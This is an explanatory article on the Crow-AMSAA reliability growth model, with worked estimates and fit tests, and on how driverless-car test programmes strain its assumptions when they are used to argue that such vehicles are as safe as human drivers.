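# Crow-AMSAA reliability growth modelling and the safety case for driverless vehicles

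## Counting failures while a vehicle is still being improved

Reliability growth modelling uses statistics to estimate how fast a machine becomes more dependable while its developers are still finding and correcting its faults. Much of it grew out of American weapons testing, in which a new radio or tank engine spends months on trial, and its design changes, before the military buys it in quantity. The best-known method, the Crow-AMSAA model, is named after the statistician Larry Crow and the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), the US Army agency where he developed it in the 1970s. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a Department of Defense handbook first published in 1981, includes the model and draws on decades of Army, Navy and Air Force programmes.

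Driverless cars develop in much the same way. A test car drives, something goes wrong, engineers change the software, and the car drives again, usually a little better. Researchers have therefore fitted growth curves to the cars' test records to estimate how safe the cars are and how safe they will be after more miles.

### Failure rates and chance

In reliability work, a failure is any event the testers have agreed to count, such as a stalled engine, a missed red light or a collision. The *failure intensity*, ρ(t), is the expected number of failures per mile when the system has accumulated t miles of testing. Its reciprocal is the *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which vehicle testers often give in miles despite the word "time". A car that fails on average once in 10,000 miles has a failure intensity of 0.0001 per mile and an MTBF of 10,000 miles.

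Real failures do not arrive every 10,000 miles on the dot. The simplest model of their scatter is the *constant-rate Poisson process*, which treats failures as independent random events. The chance of a failure in the next mile is the same however far the car has gone and however recently it last failed. Under this model the chance of exactly n failures in t miles is

(ρt)ⁿ e^(−ρt) / n!

and the chance of no failure at all is e^(−ρt). For the car above, driven 10,000 miles, ρt equals 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. So the car has a 37% chance of a clean run. It also has a 37% chance of exactly one failure and a 26% chance of two or more. A car twice as bad, with an MTBF of 5,000 miles, would still cover the same distance without a failure about one time in seven. A short clean run is weak evidence, and it gets weaker as the failure in question gets rarer.

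### Test, fix, test

A constant failure rate suits a product whose design has settled, but developers change a prototype during testing, a routine engineers call *test-fix-test*. Testers log each failure with the mileage at which it happened. Engineers then trace the cause, design a correction and install it, and testing continues with the corrected version. If a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag, for example, the team retrains the software that recognises objects, tries the new release in simulation and loads it onto the fleet. Some programmes make each correction immediately, while others wait until the end of a test phase. The Department of Defense handbook lists the timing of fixes among the factors that influence the shape of a growth curve.

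Because the vehicle changes during testing, dividing all the failures by all the miles gives a misleading failure rate. Suppose a first version of a car drives 10,000 miles and fails 40 times, a second drives 10,000 miles and fails 20 times, and a third drives 10,000 miles and fails 10 times. The total is 70 failures in 30,000 miles, or about one every 430 miles. But the third version, the one now on the road, fails about once every 1,000 miles. The combined figure includes failures from two versions no longer in use, so it makes the current failure rate look more than twice as high as it is. If the updates had introduced more faults than they removed, the combined figure would make the current car look safer than it is.

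The team could discard the earlier versions' miles and judge the third version on its own 10,000. That works tolerably here, though ten failures is a small count and chance alone could easily have made it seven or thirteen. It stops working when the team releases a fourth version. Driving 500 miles without a failure would be weak evidence that the fourth version is better, because a version with the same failure rate as the third would do so 61% of the time. Developers who update their software often are always in this position, since nearly all of their evidence concerns versions they have already replaced.

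A reliability growth model fits one falling failure-rate curve to the whole failure history, so the analyst doesn't have to discard the old miles or blend them with the new ones. The end of the curve gives the estimated current failure rate. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the curve is a power law of accumulated test mileage. Early failures help determine its slope without raising the current estimate to the early cars' failure rate.

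Engineers can also extend the same curve beyond the test data to predict the vehicle's failure rate after another million miles, or another billion. They distinguish this *extrapolated reliability*, which depends on improvement continuing as before, from *demonstrated reliability*, which is the estimate from test data for the configuration under test when the test ends.

### Disengagements, crashes and deaths

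The failures a driverless car programme can count depend on whether a safety driver is in the car. During much of the testing, a trained safety driver sits at the wheel. A *disengagement* occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode and the safety driver takes over, and either the software or the driver can initiate it. A crash during such a test reflects the performance of both the car and the safety driver, since the driver was there to prevent it. Crashes that the safety driver prevented do not appear in the crash record.

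Driverless operation removes that person. *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines such vehicles as those designed to perform the whole driving task with no expectation of an attentive human driver. Miles with no human driver in the vehicle are called *rider-only miles*. They produce no disengagements in the sense above, because nobody is on board to take over, but they do produce crashes, which show how the system performs without a human driver to intervene.

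Either kind of mileage applies only to the conditions in which the car drove it. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the vehicle to operate. An ODD might be the surface streets of one warm city, at up to 45 miles an hour and never in snow. In its comments on the UN rules discussed below, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association, pointed out that manufacturers have their own reason to define an ODD precisely, since a loose one adds to the testing they must do. When a company adds motorways or a new city, it also adds hazards that the vehicle did not encounter in its earlier miles.

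A *crash* here is a collision, with or without injury. In the United States, NHTSA's official census of *fatal crashes* includes any motor vehicle crash on a public road that kills at least one person, inside or outside a vehicle, within 30 days.

These events differ widely in frequency. Test fleets have reported disengagements as often as every few miles and as rarely as once in tens of thousands of miles. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash roughly once in half a million miles. RAND's *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016) gives national figures for 2013 of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or one every 1.3 million miles, and about one death per 100 million miles, so injuries are some 70 times as frequent as deaths. A car that disengages once in 10,000 miles does so about 9,000 times as often as American traffic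 kills someone. A test programme can collect hundreds of disengagements in a year and expect no deaths, which is why growth curves for driverless cars start from disengagements.

### The human standard

The usual benchmark for deaths is the national rate. In 2013, the year whose data RAND used, 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) shows the rate rising to 1.38 in 2021, then falling to 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. The latest official figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of 10 November 2026, is an estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. But the rate was higher in the second half than in the first in every year from 2014 to 2025,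 so 1.10 is the safer figure to use.

A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is a failure intensity of 0.000000011 deaths per mile, or one death in about 91 million miles. If deaths follow a Poisson process, a fleet with the same death rate as American traffic would have a 37% chance of driving those 91 million miles without killing anyone. RAND therefore estimated that clearly demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of test miles, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions.

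The human benchmark is also an average, covering lorries and motorcycles, empty rural highways and city centres, and sober and drunk drivers. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's estimates of state fatality rates ranged from 0.47 in Minnesota to 1.60 in Mississippi, excluding Alaska, which had five deaths. None of these averages matches the conditions a driverless fleet meets in one city, so researchers who study fleets in service try to match the human benchmark to the fleet's own roads.

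The law in Great Britain uses yet another comparison. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Officials will use the principles to decide which self-driving vehicles may go on public roads, according to the government's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*. The draft contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's briefing, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the public had until 9 September 2026 to comment.

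The United Nations has adopted a standard with nearly the same wording. In January 2026, a working party of its vehicle standards forum approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The full forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they require systems to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

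Adoption did not put the rules into force. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explained that the forum had voted twice on identical texts, under two treaties with different members:

- Under the 1958 agreement, a country accepts vehicles approved in another member country without further checks. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month, which the notice rules out.
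- Under the 1998 agreement, which the United States, China and Canada used for their votes, there is no such mutual acceptance. Each country decides how much of the text to bring into its own law, as set out in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the June vote alone binds no American manufacturer.

The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to the vehicle's occupants and other road users, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

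Neither the British statute nor the UN principle gives a figure for how many deaths per mile a competent and careful driver causes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported the UN text overall, objected in February 2026 that the human comparison had no defined baseline and no stated way of showing that a vehicle had reached it. Proposed guidance on the phrase, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single method would count as better than another. A manufacturer could therefore make a statistical argument about deaths per mile, or an argument that doesn't use deaths at all.

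A regulator would presumably set a figure lower than the national rate. According to RAND's release, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, and a competent and careful driver is by definition not drunk. A vehicle that equalled the 2025 rate of 1.10 would match American traffic, drunk drivers included, and could still fall short of what the British and UN texts ask for. The national rate is therefore a lenient version of the standard, yet it is already thousands of times lower than the failure rates that test programmes can observe directly. Can a curve of falling failure rates show that a vehicle meets that rate?

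## How the Crow-AMSAA model estimates a falling failure rate

### Duane's straight line

The model started from a pattern in old test records. In 1962 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, wrote a report on how often several kinds of equipment had failed during development. According to SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, there were five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), Duane concluded that these very different machines had improved at remarkably similar rates.

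Duane took the number of failures so far, divided it by the test hours so far, and plotted this cumulative failure rate against the hours on log-log paper, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. On such paper the distance from 10 to 100 hours is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. The points fell roughly along a straight line sloping downwards. If N(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours, the line has the equation

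ln(N(t)/t) = ln λ − α ln t

where α, the growth rate, is the steepness of the line and λ sets its height. Removing the logarithms leaves a power law:

N(t) = λt^(1−α) = λt^β

where β = 1 − α.

ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a chapter in a reliability software company's manual, gives an example in which a complex system had 2 failures by 200 hours, 3 by 400, 4 by 600 and 11 by 3,000. Dividing hours by failures gives a cumulative MTBF of 100, 133, 150 and 273 hours. A log-log line through the first and last points has a slope of 0.37. It gives an MTBF of 129 hours at 400 hours and 150 at 600, close to the observed values, though four points are very few.

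The cumulative rate lags behind the machine's present condition, as the combined figure for the three car versions did. The present rate is the slope of N(t), which is β times the cumulative rate. In ReliaSoft's example β is 0.63, so the present MTBF at 3,000 hours is the cumulative MTBF of 273 hours divided by 0.63, or about 433 hours. On a log-log plot, the line for the present MTBF runs parallel to the cumulative line and a fixed distance above it.

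Engineers used the slope as a planning figure. ReliaSoft lists values of α from 0.24 for a computer system to 0.65 for aerospace electronics. The aerospace figure is 0.57 if engineers count every malfunction instead of only the relevant ones, so the growth rate depends partly on what they count as a failure. *Duane plots*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same straight-line pattern in many sets of test data and puts typical industry values of α between 0.3 and 0.6.

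No theory could predict the slope of Duane's line for a new machine. The method also made no allowance for chance, so an engineer could read an MTBF off the line but could not tell whether the improvement was larger than random scatter would produce. The plot hides some of that scatter because each point includes all the failures counted in earlier points.

### From a staircase to a curve

Larry Crow gave Duane's power law the statistical basis it lacked by treating failures as a Poisson process with a changing rate. In Crow's model, the power law gives the expected number of failures, and the actual number varies around it by chance.

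Suppose engineers modify a prototype after t₁ hours of accumulated testing, again after t₂ hours, and so on. The machine stays the same between modifications, so its failure intensity is constant in each stretch, equal to ρ₁ before the first change, ρ₂ between the first and second, and so on. The number of failures in each stretch then follows a Poisson distribution, with an expected value of the intensity multiplied by the hours. If several prototypes run at once in the same configuration, their hours add together.

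The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its expected value is the sum of their expected values. If a prototype has an intensity of 0.20 failures per hour for its first 50 hours, 0.10 for the next 50 and 0.08 for the 100 after that, the expected number of failures is 10 + 5 + 8 = 23. The Poisson formula with a mean of 23 then gives the probability of any given total. On a graph of intensity against hours, the intensity falls in steps, and the expected number of failures is the area beneath them.

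A real programme may have dozens of steps with only one or two failures on each, far too few to estimate each step separately. Crow therefore replaced the staircase with a smooth curve that has just two constants:

ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1)

The area under this curve from 0 to t is λt^β, which is Duane's power law. So the expected number of failures by time t is λt^β, the expected number between t₁ and t₂ is λt₂^β − λt₁^β, and the probability of exactly n failures by time t is

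(λt^β)ⁿ e^(−λt^β) / n!

The instantaneous MTBF, which describes the machine as it stands at time t, is

m(t) = 1 / (λβt^(β−1))

Ziad and Ellner (1988), in *Statistical Precision and Robustness of the AMSAA Continuous Reliability Growth Estimators*, tested whether the smoothing distorts the estimates by simulating thousands of test histories, some from the smooth curve and some from staircases with different numbers of steps. With about five or more configurations, their number had little effect on the precision of the final MTBF estimate. The approximation was poorer for tests with many failures and few configurations, where each step is long enough for its flatness to matter.

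Engineers also call the model the power law process or the Weibull process. The second name causes confusion because the formula for ρ(t) is the same as the failure rate of the Weibull distribution, a standard model for the life of a single component. Crow's *Practical Methods for Analyzing the Reliability of Repairable Systems* explains the difference with a car. The Weibull distribution can describe the time to the first breakdown but not the breakdowns that follow, because replacing a failed water pump gets the car running again without making it new. The power law process covers the whole sequence of breakdowns, so the statistical procedures for fitting a Weibull distribution do not work for it.

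### What β controls

The scale parameter λ depends on the unit of measurement. It equals the expected number of failures in the first hour, or in the first mile if t is in miles. The shape parameter β has no units and determines whether the machine is improving:

- If β is below 1, the intensity falls as testing accumulates, and the growth rate α is positive.
- If β equals 1, the intensity is λ at all times. The model becomes the constant-rate Poisson process, and there is no growth.
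- If β is above 1, the intensity rises. In a development programme this would mean that changes were introducing more faults than they removed, or that the prototype was wearing out.

Multiplying the accumulated test time by ten multiplies the intensity by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point.

| β | α | Failure intensity after ten times the testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 158% of its earlier value |
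| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |

At the growth rates NIST considers typical, ten times the testing cuts the failure rate to between a half and a quarter of its earlier value. Each hour of testing therefore reduces the failure rate by less as the programme goes on. A prototype with α of 0.3 that has halved its failure rate between 100 and 1,000 hours needs to reach 10,000 hours to halve it again. A small error in β compounds with each tenfold increase in testing.

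When β is below 1, the formula gives an infinite intensity at the start of the test. This causes few problems because the expected number of failures, λt^β, is still finite, and in practice engineers treat the machine's failure rate as constant until the first modification.

### Estimating the two constants

The standard way to fit the curve is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the values of λ and β that make the observed failures most probable. Suppose that a test stops at a time T fixed in advance, after F failures at accumulated times X₁, X₂ and so on up to X_F. The likelihood of that record is the intensity at each moment when a failure occurred, multiplied by the probability that no failures occurred at any other moment:

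ρ(X₁) × ρ(X₂) × … × ρ(X_F) × e^(−λT^β)

Its logarithm is easier to handle:

F ln λ + F ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln Xᵢ − λT^β

At the maximum, a small change in either constant makes no difference to this expression. Wheeler (1990), in *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines*, works through the calculus for NASA. Differentiating with respect to λ and setting the result to zero gives

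λ̂ = F / T^β̂

where the hats mark estimates. This requires the fitted curve to predict exactly F failures by the end of the test. Doing the same for β, and substituting for λ, gives

β̂ = F / Σ ln(T/Xᵢ)

The sum in the denominator measures how early the failures came. A failure halfway through the test adds ln 2, or 0.69, while one that comes 1% of the way through adds 4.6. If failures arrive at a constant rate, these terms average about 1 and β̂ is near 1. Failures that cluster early raise the average, which brings β̂ below 1.

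Putting the two estimates into the intensity formula at time T gives a simple result:

ρ̂(T) = β̂F / T  and  m̂(T) = T / (β̂F)

The model estimates the current failure rate by multiplying the average failure rate, F/T, by β̂. If β̂ is 0.7, the estimated current rate is 70% of the average.

Some tests stop after a set number of failures instead of at a fixed time. T is then the time of the last failure, and the last term in the sum is zero. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* gives an example with 22 failures, the last at 620 hours. The formula gives a β̂ of 0.614 and an MTBF of 46 hours at the end of the test, compared with an average of 28 hours over the whole test.

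In small samples β̂ tends to be slightly too high, so analysts often multiply it by (F − 1)/F for a test of fixed length, or by (F − 2)/F for one that ends at a failure. The corrected value is the *unbiased* estimate.

### Two prototypes and 300 hours

The Department of Defense handbook illustrates the method with two prototypes that ran at the same time while engineers changed the design. Each failure's cumulative time is the sum of the hours on both machines when it occurred. For example, the fifth failure came when the first prototype had run for 20.5 hours and the second for 0.9, so its cumulative time is 21.4 hours. The handbook's text gives each prototype 150 hours, but its data table ends with 132.4 hours on one and 167.6 on the other. Both pairs add up to 300 hours, and the formulas use only that total.

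The data table has 27 failures. Here they are in blocks of 50 hours, with the number that the fitted curve predicts for each block:

| Cumulative hours | Times of failure | Failures | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 2.6, 16.5, 16.5, 17.0, 21.4, 29.1, 33.3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 50–100 | 56.5, 63.1, 70.6, 73.0, 77.7, 93.9, 95.5, 98.1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 100–150 | 101.1, 132.0, 142.2, 147.7, 149.0 | 5 | 4.1 |
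| 150–200 | 167.2, 190.7, 193.0, 198.7 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 200–250 | none | 0 | 3.5 |
| 250–300 | 251.9, 282.5, 286.1 | 3 | 3.3 |

The fit takes four steps:

1. Add up ln(300/Xᵢ) for the 27 failures, which gives 37.69. The first failure alone, at 2.6 hours, contributes 4.75 of that.
2. Divide 27 by 37.69 to get β̂ = 0.716, a growth rate α of 0.284.
3. Divide 27 by 300^0.7163 to get λ̂ = 0.454.
4. Multiply 0.716 by 27/300 to get a final intensity of 0.064 failures per hour, whose reciprocal is an MTBF of 15.5 hours.

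The plain average is 11.1 hours per failure (300 hours divided by 27 failures). The model's estimate for the final machine is 40% higher, at 15.5 hours, because 20 of the failures fell in the first 150 hours and only 7 in the second 150. If the engineers stopped changing the design at this point, the model would assume that later failures occur at a constant rate with an MTBF of 15.5 hours, which gives a 52% chance of running for ten hours without one. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) points out that such an estimate generally takes no account of fixes made after the last test.

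The current handbook, the 2011 edition, gives different answers for this example. It prints the same 27 failure times, but its text gives a total of 45 failures, with β̂ = 0.826, λ̂ = 0.404 and a final MTBF of 8.07 hours. These results are consistent with one another, since 300 / (0.826 × 45) = 8.07, but they do not follow from the printed data. According to ReliaSoft's *Multiple Systems (Known Operating Times) Data Reference Example*, which checks the company's software against the 2009 edition, that edition gave 0.716, 0.454 and 15.5 hours for the same failure times. The 2011 figures therefore seem to come from another data set, mistakenly attached to the old table. They put the final MTBF at little more than half the 2009 value.

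### How far off the estimates could be

Twenty-seven failures is a small sample, and a second test of equally good prototypes would produce different failure times and a different β̂. Crow's statistical version makes it possible to calculate how much β̂ would typically vary between such tests.

For a test of fixed length, Ziad and Ellner show that 2Fβ/β̂ follows the chi-square distribution with 2F degrees of freedom, a distribution with published tables. The two ends of a 90% interval for β are therefore

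β̂ × χ² / 2F

with χ² taken from the table at the 5% and 95% points. For 54 degrees of freedom these are 38.1 and 72.2, so the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.96. The growth rate α could then be anywhere from 0.04, which is hardly any improvement, to 0.49, which is faster than most of the equipment in ReliaSoft's list. A 95% interval is wider still, from 0.47 to 1.01, and includes the possibility of no growth at all. The evidence that these prototypes improved is fairly good, but the evidence about how quickly is poor.

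ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*, a page in an online reliability reference, divides by 2(F − 1) instead of 2F. This gives the same limits, 0.51 and 0.96, if β̂ is the unbiased estimate, 0.690 in this example. Using 0.716 in that formula gives the wrong limits, 0.53 and 0.99.

The interval for the final MTBF must account for random variation in both the number and the timing of failures. This is awkward to calculate, so analysts use tables of multipliers that depend only on F and the confidence level. For 27 failures at 90% confidence, Wheeler gives 0.6362 and 1.6818. Multiplying the 15.5-hour estimate by these gives an interval from 9.9 to 26.1 hours, which extends further above the estimate than below it and includes the plain average of 11.1 hours.

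ReliaWiki's *Failure Times Crow-AMSAA Example* uses such a limit to decide whether a prototype passes. It takes the same 27 times and requires an MTBF of at least 10 hours with 90% confidence. The one-sided lower limit is 10.8 hours, so the prototype qualifies. If the requirement had been 95% confidence, the lower limit would have been the 9.9 hours calculated above, and the prototype would have narrowly failed.

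Ziad and Ellner found that the precision of the final MTBF estimate depends only on the expected number of failures, not on the length of the test in itself. With 26 expected failures, the estimate has an 80% chance of falling within 36% of the true value. Narrowing that margin to 20% takes 93 expected failures. The expected number of failures is the test length T divided by the product of β and the final MTBF. A system with α of 0.2 that is to reach an MTBF of 168 hours therefore needs about 12,500 hours of testing, some 74 times the MTBF, to produce 93 expected failures. If failures are rarer, the test must be proportionately longer.

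### Checking the fit

The intervals assume that the power law is the right kind of curve. To test that assumption when they know the exact failure times, analysts use the *Cramér-von Mises* statistic, which compares two fractions at each failure. One is the share of all the failures that had actually occurred. The other is the share that the curve predicts by that time, (Xᵢ/T)^β, since both the λ and the total cancel. The statistic is

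C² = 1/(12F) + Σ [ (Xᵢ/T)^β̄ − (2i − 1)/(2F) ]²

where β̄ is the unbiased estimate and i is the failure's place in the sequence. The term (2i − 1)/(2F) puts each failure at the middle of its own step in the count, so the 1st of 27 stands at 1/54 and the last at 53/54. A large total means that the failures wandered far from the curve.

In the 300-hour example, β̄ is 0.690. The largest gap between the curve and the data is at the 24th failure, at 198.7 hours. By then 87% of the failures had happened, while the curve predicts 75%. The prototypes then ran for 53 hours without another failure. The squares of all 27 gaps add up to C² = 0.091.

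Analysts compare this statistic with a critical value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if the model were correct. In ReliaSoft's table, the critical value is 0.217 for 20 failures and 0.218 for 30. The statistic of 0.091 is well below both, so the test gives no reason to reject the power law.

The goodness-of-fit test in the 2011 handbook matches the printed data. The text describes a test of 45 failures, but its statistic of 0.0915 and critical value of 0.218 are practically the same as those for the 27 times. For 45 failures, ReliaSoft's table would give a critical value of 0.219. An editor seems to have replaced the estimates and left the old test in place.

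Passing the test is weak evidence for the curve, because with 27 failures the statistic can detect only a large departure from it, and other falling curves would probably pass too. In the block table above, the curve predicts 3.5 failures between 200 and 250 hours, but none occurred. That could be luck, or it could reflect a large improvement that the smooth curve has spread over the whole test. The handbook also advises analysts to plot the observed failure rates against the fitted curve, because a graph may reveal a pattern that is not visible in a single number.

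### When only totals are available

Many test records give the number of failures in each period without the exact times. The model still works if there are at least three periods and at least two of them contain failures. The expected number of failures in each period is λt^β at its end minus λt^β at its start. The maximum likelihood estimate of β, β̂, is the value that best matches the expected numbers to the observed ones. It has no direct formula in this case, so a computer finds it by trying successive values. The estimate of λ is again the total number of failures divided by T^β̂.

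The handbook's example is an aircraft that mechanics inspected every 20 flight hours. Over the five periods, they found 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures. Fitting the model to these counts gives β̂ = 0.753 and λ̂ = 1.53. The fitted curve predicts 7.58 failures in the last 20 hours, an MTBF of 2.6 hours. For grouped data, the handbook uses this average over the last period as the estimate of current reliability.

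The chi-square test checks how well the model fits totals. For each period, the analyst squares the difference between observed and expected failures and divides by the expected number, then adds the results. Periods with fewer than five expected failures must be merged with their neighbours. The aircraft's sum is 5.5, below the critical value of 7.8, so the model passes. But two-thirds of that sum comes from the second period, when the mechanics found 16 failures against an expected 10.

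The same method applies to the imaginary car in the previous section, whose three software versions failed 40, 20 and 10 times in successive stretches of 10,000 miles. The best-fitting β is about 0.50, and the curve predicts 40.6, 16.6 and 12.7 failures. The last figure gives an MTBF of about 790 miles. This is below the 1,000 miles the third version achieved, but much closer than the 430 miles that come from pooling all the failures. The car halved its failure rate with each release, whereas under a power law with β of 0.50 the percentage reduction shrinks from one equal stretch to the next. The chi-square statistic is 1.3 against a critical value of 3.8, so the test does not detect the difference even with 70 failures.

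## What the model assumes and how driverless vehicle programmes depart from it

The Department of Defense handbook states only two formal assumptions for the Crow-AMSAA model: test duration is continuous, as miles and hours are, and failures within a test phase follow a Poisson process whose expected number is a power law. It lists the practical conditions separately, as limitations, and driverless vehicle programmes have difficulty meeting nearly all of them. A goodness-of-fit test cannot show whether the test roads resembled the roads where the vehicles will operate, or whether the engineers' fixes will last.

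One reason is that the method was developed for machinery. In the 2009 edition of its handbook, the Department of Defense noted that it did not intend the handbook to cover software reliability growth testing and planning. Analysts were to count software failures when they occurred in tests of the whole system. The foreword and scope of the 2011 edition contain no such note, but software still fails differently from hardware. The panel behind the National Research Council's 2015 review pointed out that code responds the same way every time it meets the same situation, so the randomness lies in which situations arise. For a car, those situations come from the roads it drives on, so a failure rate describes the software and its roads together.

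### Software arrives in batches

A test phase is a stretch of testing with one set of objectives. Army programmes often end a phase with a corrective action period, when engineers install the fixes they have saved up. The Crow-AMSAA model covers a single phase. It uses a smooth curve to approximate a failure rate that really changes in steps, which works only while the steps are small. Installing a large batch of fixes causes a large, sudden drop in the failure rate, and according to the Department of Defense handbook, the model will not fit such data.

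Driverless car developers release their changes in batches, as software updates. Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles on one release and fails once every 1,000 miles, then drives 50,000 miles on the next and fails once every 5,000. If the 60 failures are evenly spaced within each release, the maximum likelihood formula gives a β̂ of 0.68 and a current MTBF of about 2,400 miles, roughly half the second release's actual 5,000. The Cramér-von Mises test detects the poor fit in this case, with a statistic of about 0.56 against a critical value of 0.22, but it would miss smaller improvements between releases.

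The opposite problem arises between releases. The National Academies panel objected that the power law has reliability growing continuously, even while testers run an unchanged design. A large fleet might drive a million miles on one release, and the curve would show reliability improving over those miles although the design had not changed.

An analyst could start a new curve with each release, but would again have to judge each version on its own few failures. The handbook justifies a restart only if the test environment brings a new set of failure types or the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A routine release meets neither condition, but replacing the whole driving system with a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands arguably amounts to a new programme.

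### Improvement that the odometer does not record

According to the handbook, extrapolating the curve also requires test conditions and engineering effort to stay as they are. The model measures that effort in test miles, which works if each mile brings roughly the same amount of learning.

Driverless car engineers do much of their learning through work that adds no road miles. *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, from Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving systems, describes one AI tool that searches millions of hours of driving data for the patterns behind rare failures and another that simulates the scenarios involved. Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* adds that engineers can make rare events more frequent in simulation than they are in traffic.

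The estimate of current reliability is still valid, since the road failures measure the result, but the extrapolation may not be. Suppose a developer drives 1 million miles in a year while simulating many more, and its failure record gives an α of 0.6. The next year it expands the fleet and drives another 99 million. This raises accumulated mileage a hundredfold, so the curve predicts that the failure rate will fall to 6% of its value at the end of the first year. But the engineers have had only one more year of simulation and retraining. If that work produced most of the earlier growth, there is no reason to expect so large an improvement.

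Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, told a NASA workshop that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" (*Software Risk and Autonomy*, 2018). Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) described the related "pesticide paradox", in which a program fixed until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. A team could therefore see steep reliability growth in simulation and little on the road.

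### Roads that match the service

The model is inaccurate if the test doesn't reflect the *mission profile*, the planned mix of uses and conditions. The National Academies panel gave the example of a system that testers run first in the cold, where they find and fix some faults, and then in the heat. Its reliability may appear to decline although it has fewer faults than before. An analyst can't correct for the change by calculation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that nobody knew how to describe the stress of one software environment in a way that would allow it to be converted into the stress of another.

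A change of route alone can distort the curve. A car might fail once in 10,000 miles on suburban streets and once in 1,000 miles downtown. With half its miles downtown, it would fail about once in 1,800 miles. If the company cut the downtown share to a tenth, it would fail about once in 5,300 miles. The failure rate would drop by about two-thirds, and the curve would show healthy growth, though no one had changed the software.

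Successful companies instead widen their ODDs while they test. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox had mishaps as they entered new markets, many of them in fairly common situations, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, predict that when software moves into a new mode of use, its guaranteed reliability drops because it has effectively no experience there. Reliability then has to build up again, which produces a sawtooth pattern. The drops average out over the long run, provided the software has by then covered every mode. A fleet that adds cities every year does not reach that point until it stops expanding.

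The handbook has a partial remedy, *balanced test intervals*. For a tank, each block of testing should contain the planned number of rounds fired and the planned shares of main road, secondary road and open country. A car developer could fix the shares of night driving, rain and motorway in the same way. This prevents drift in the mix of test conditions from distorting the curve, but it does not help if the plan changes. The panel considered a separate growth curve for each environment and thought the idea perhaps "somewhat extreme". For a driverless fleet it would mean a curve for each city or road type, with fewer failures from which to estimate each one.

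### Fixes that hold in service

Engineers sometimes keep a test going with temporary fixes that the production version will not have. The Department of Defense handbook calls these *non-tactical fixes* and warns that a significant number of them inflates the growth rate. Rerouting driverless test cars around an awkward junction is a non-tactical fix unless the commercial service will also avoid that junction.

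The same question applies on a larger scale to remote staff. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which the car requests help from a remote assistant when it cannot resolve a situation. If a company tests with one assistant for every three cars and then operates with one for every thirty, the failure rate measured in testing is for a different system from the one in service.

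Retraining also makes it harder to fix one fault without causing another. A programmer can often correct ordinary code by changing a few lines and leaving the rest alone. Retraining a neural network adjusts a great many of its parameters at once, so a car that has learned to stop for school buses may become worse at something else, and a problem that engineers had solved two releases earlier may return. Sometimes retraining doesn't correct the original fault at all. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

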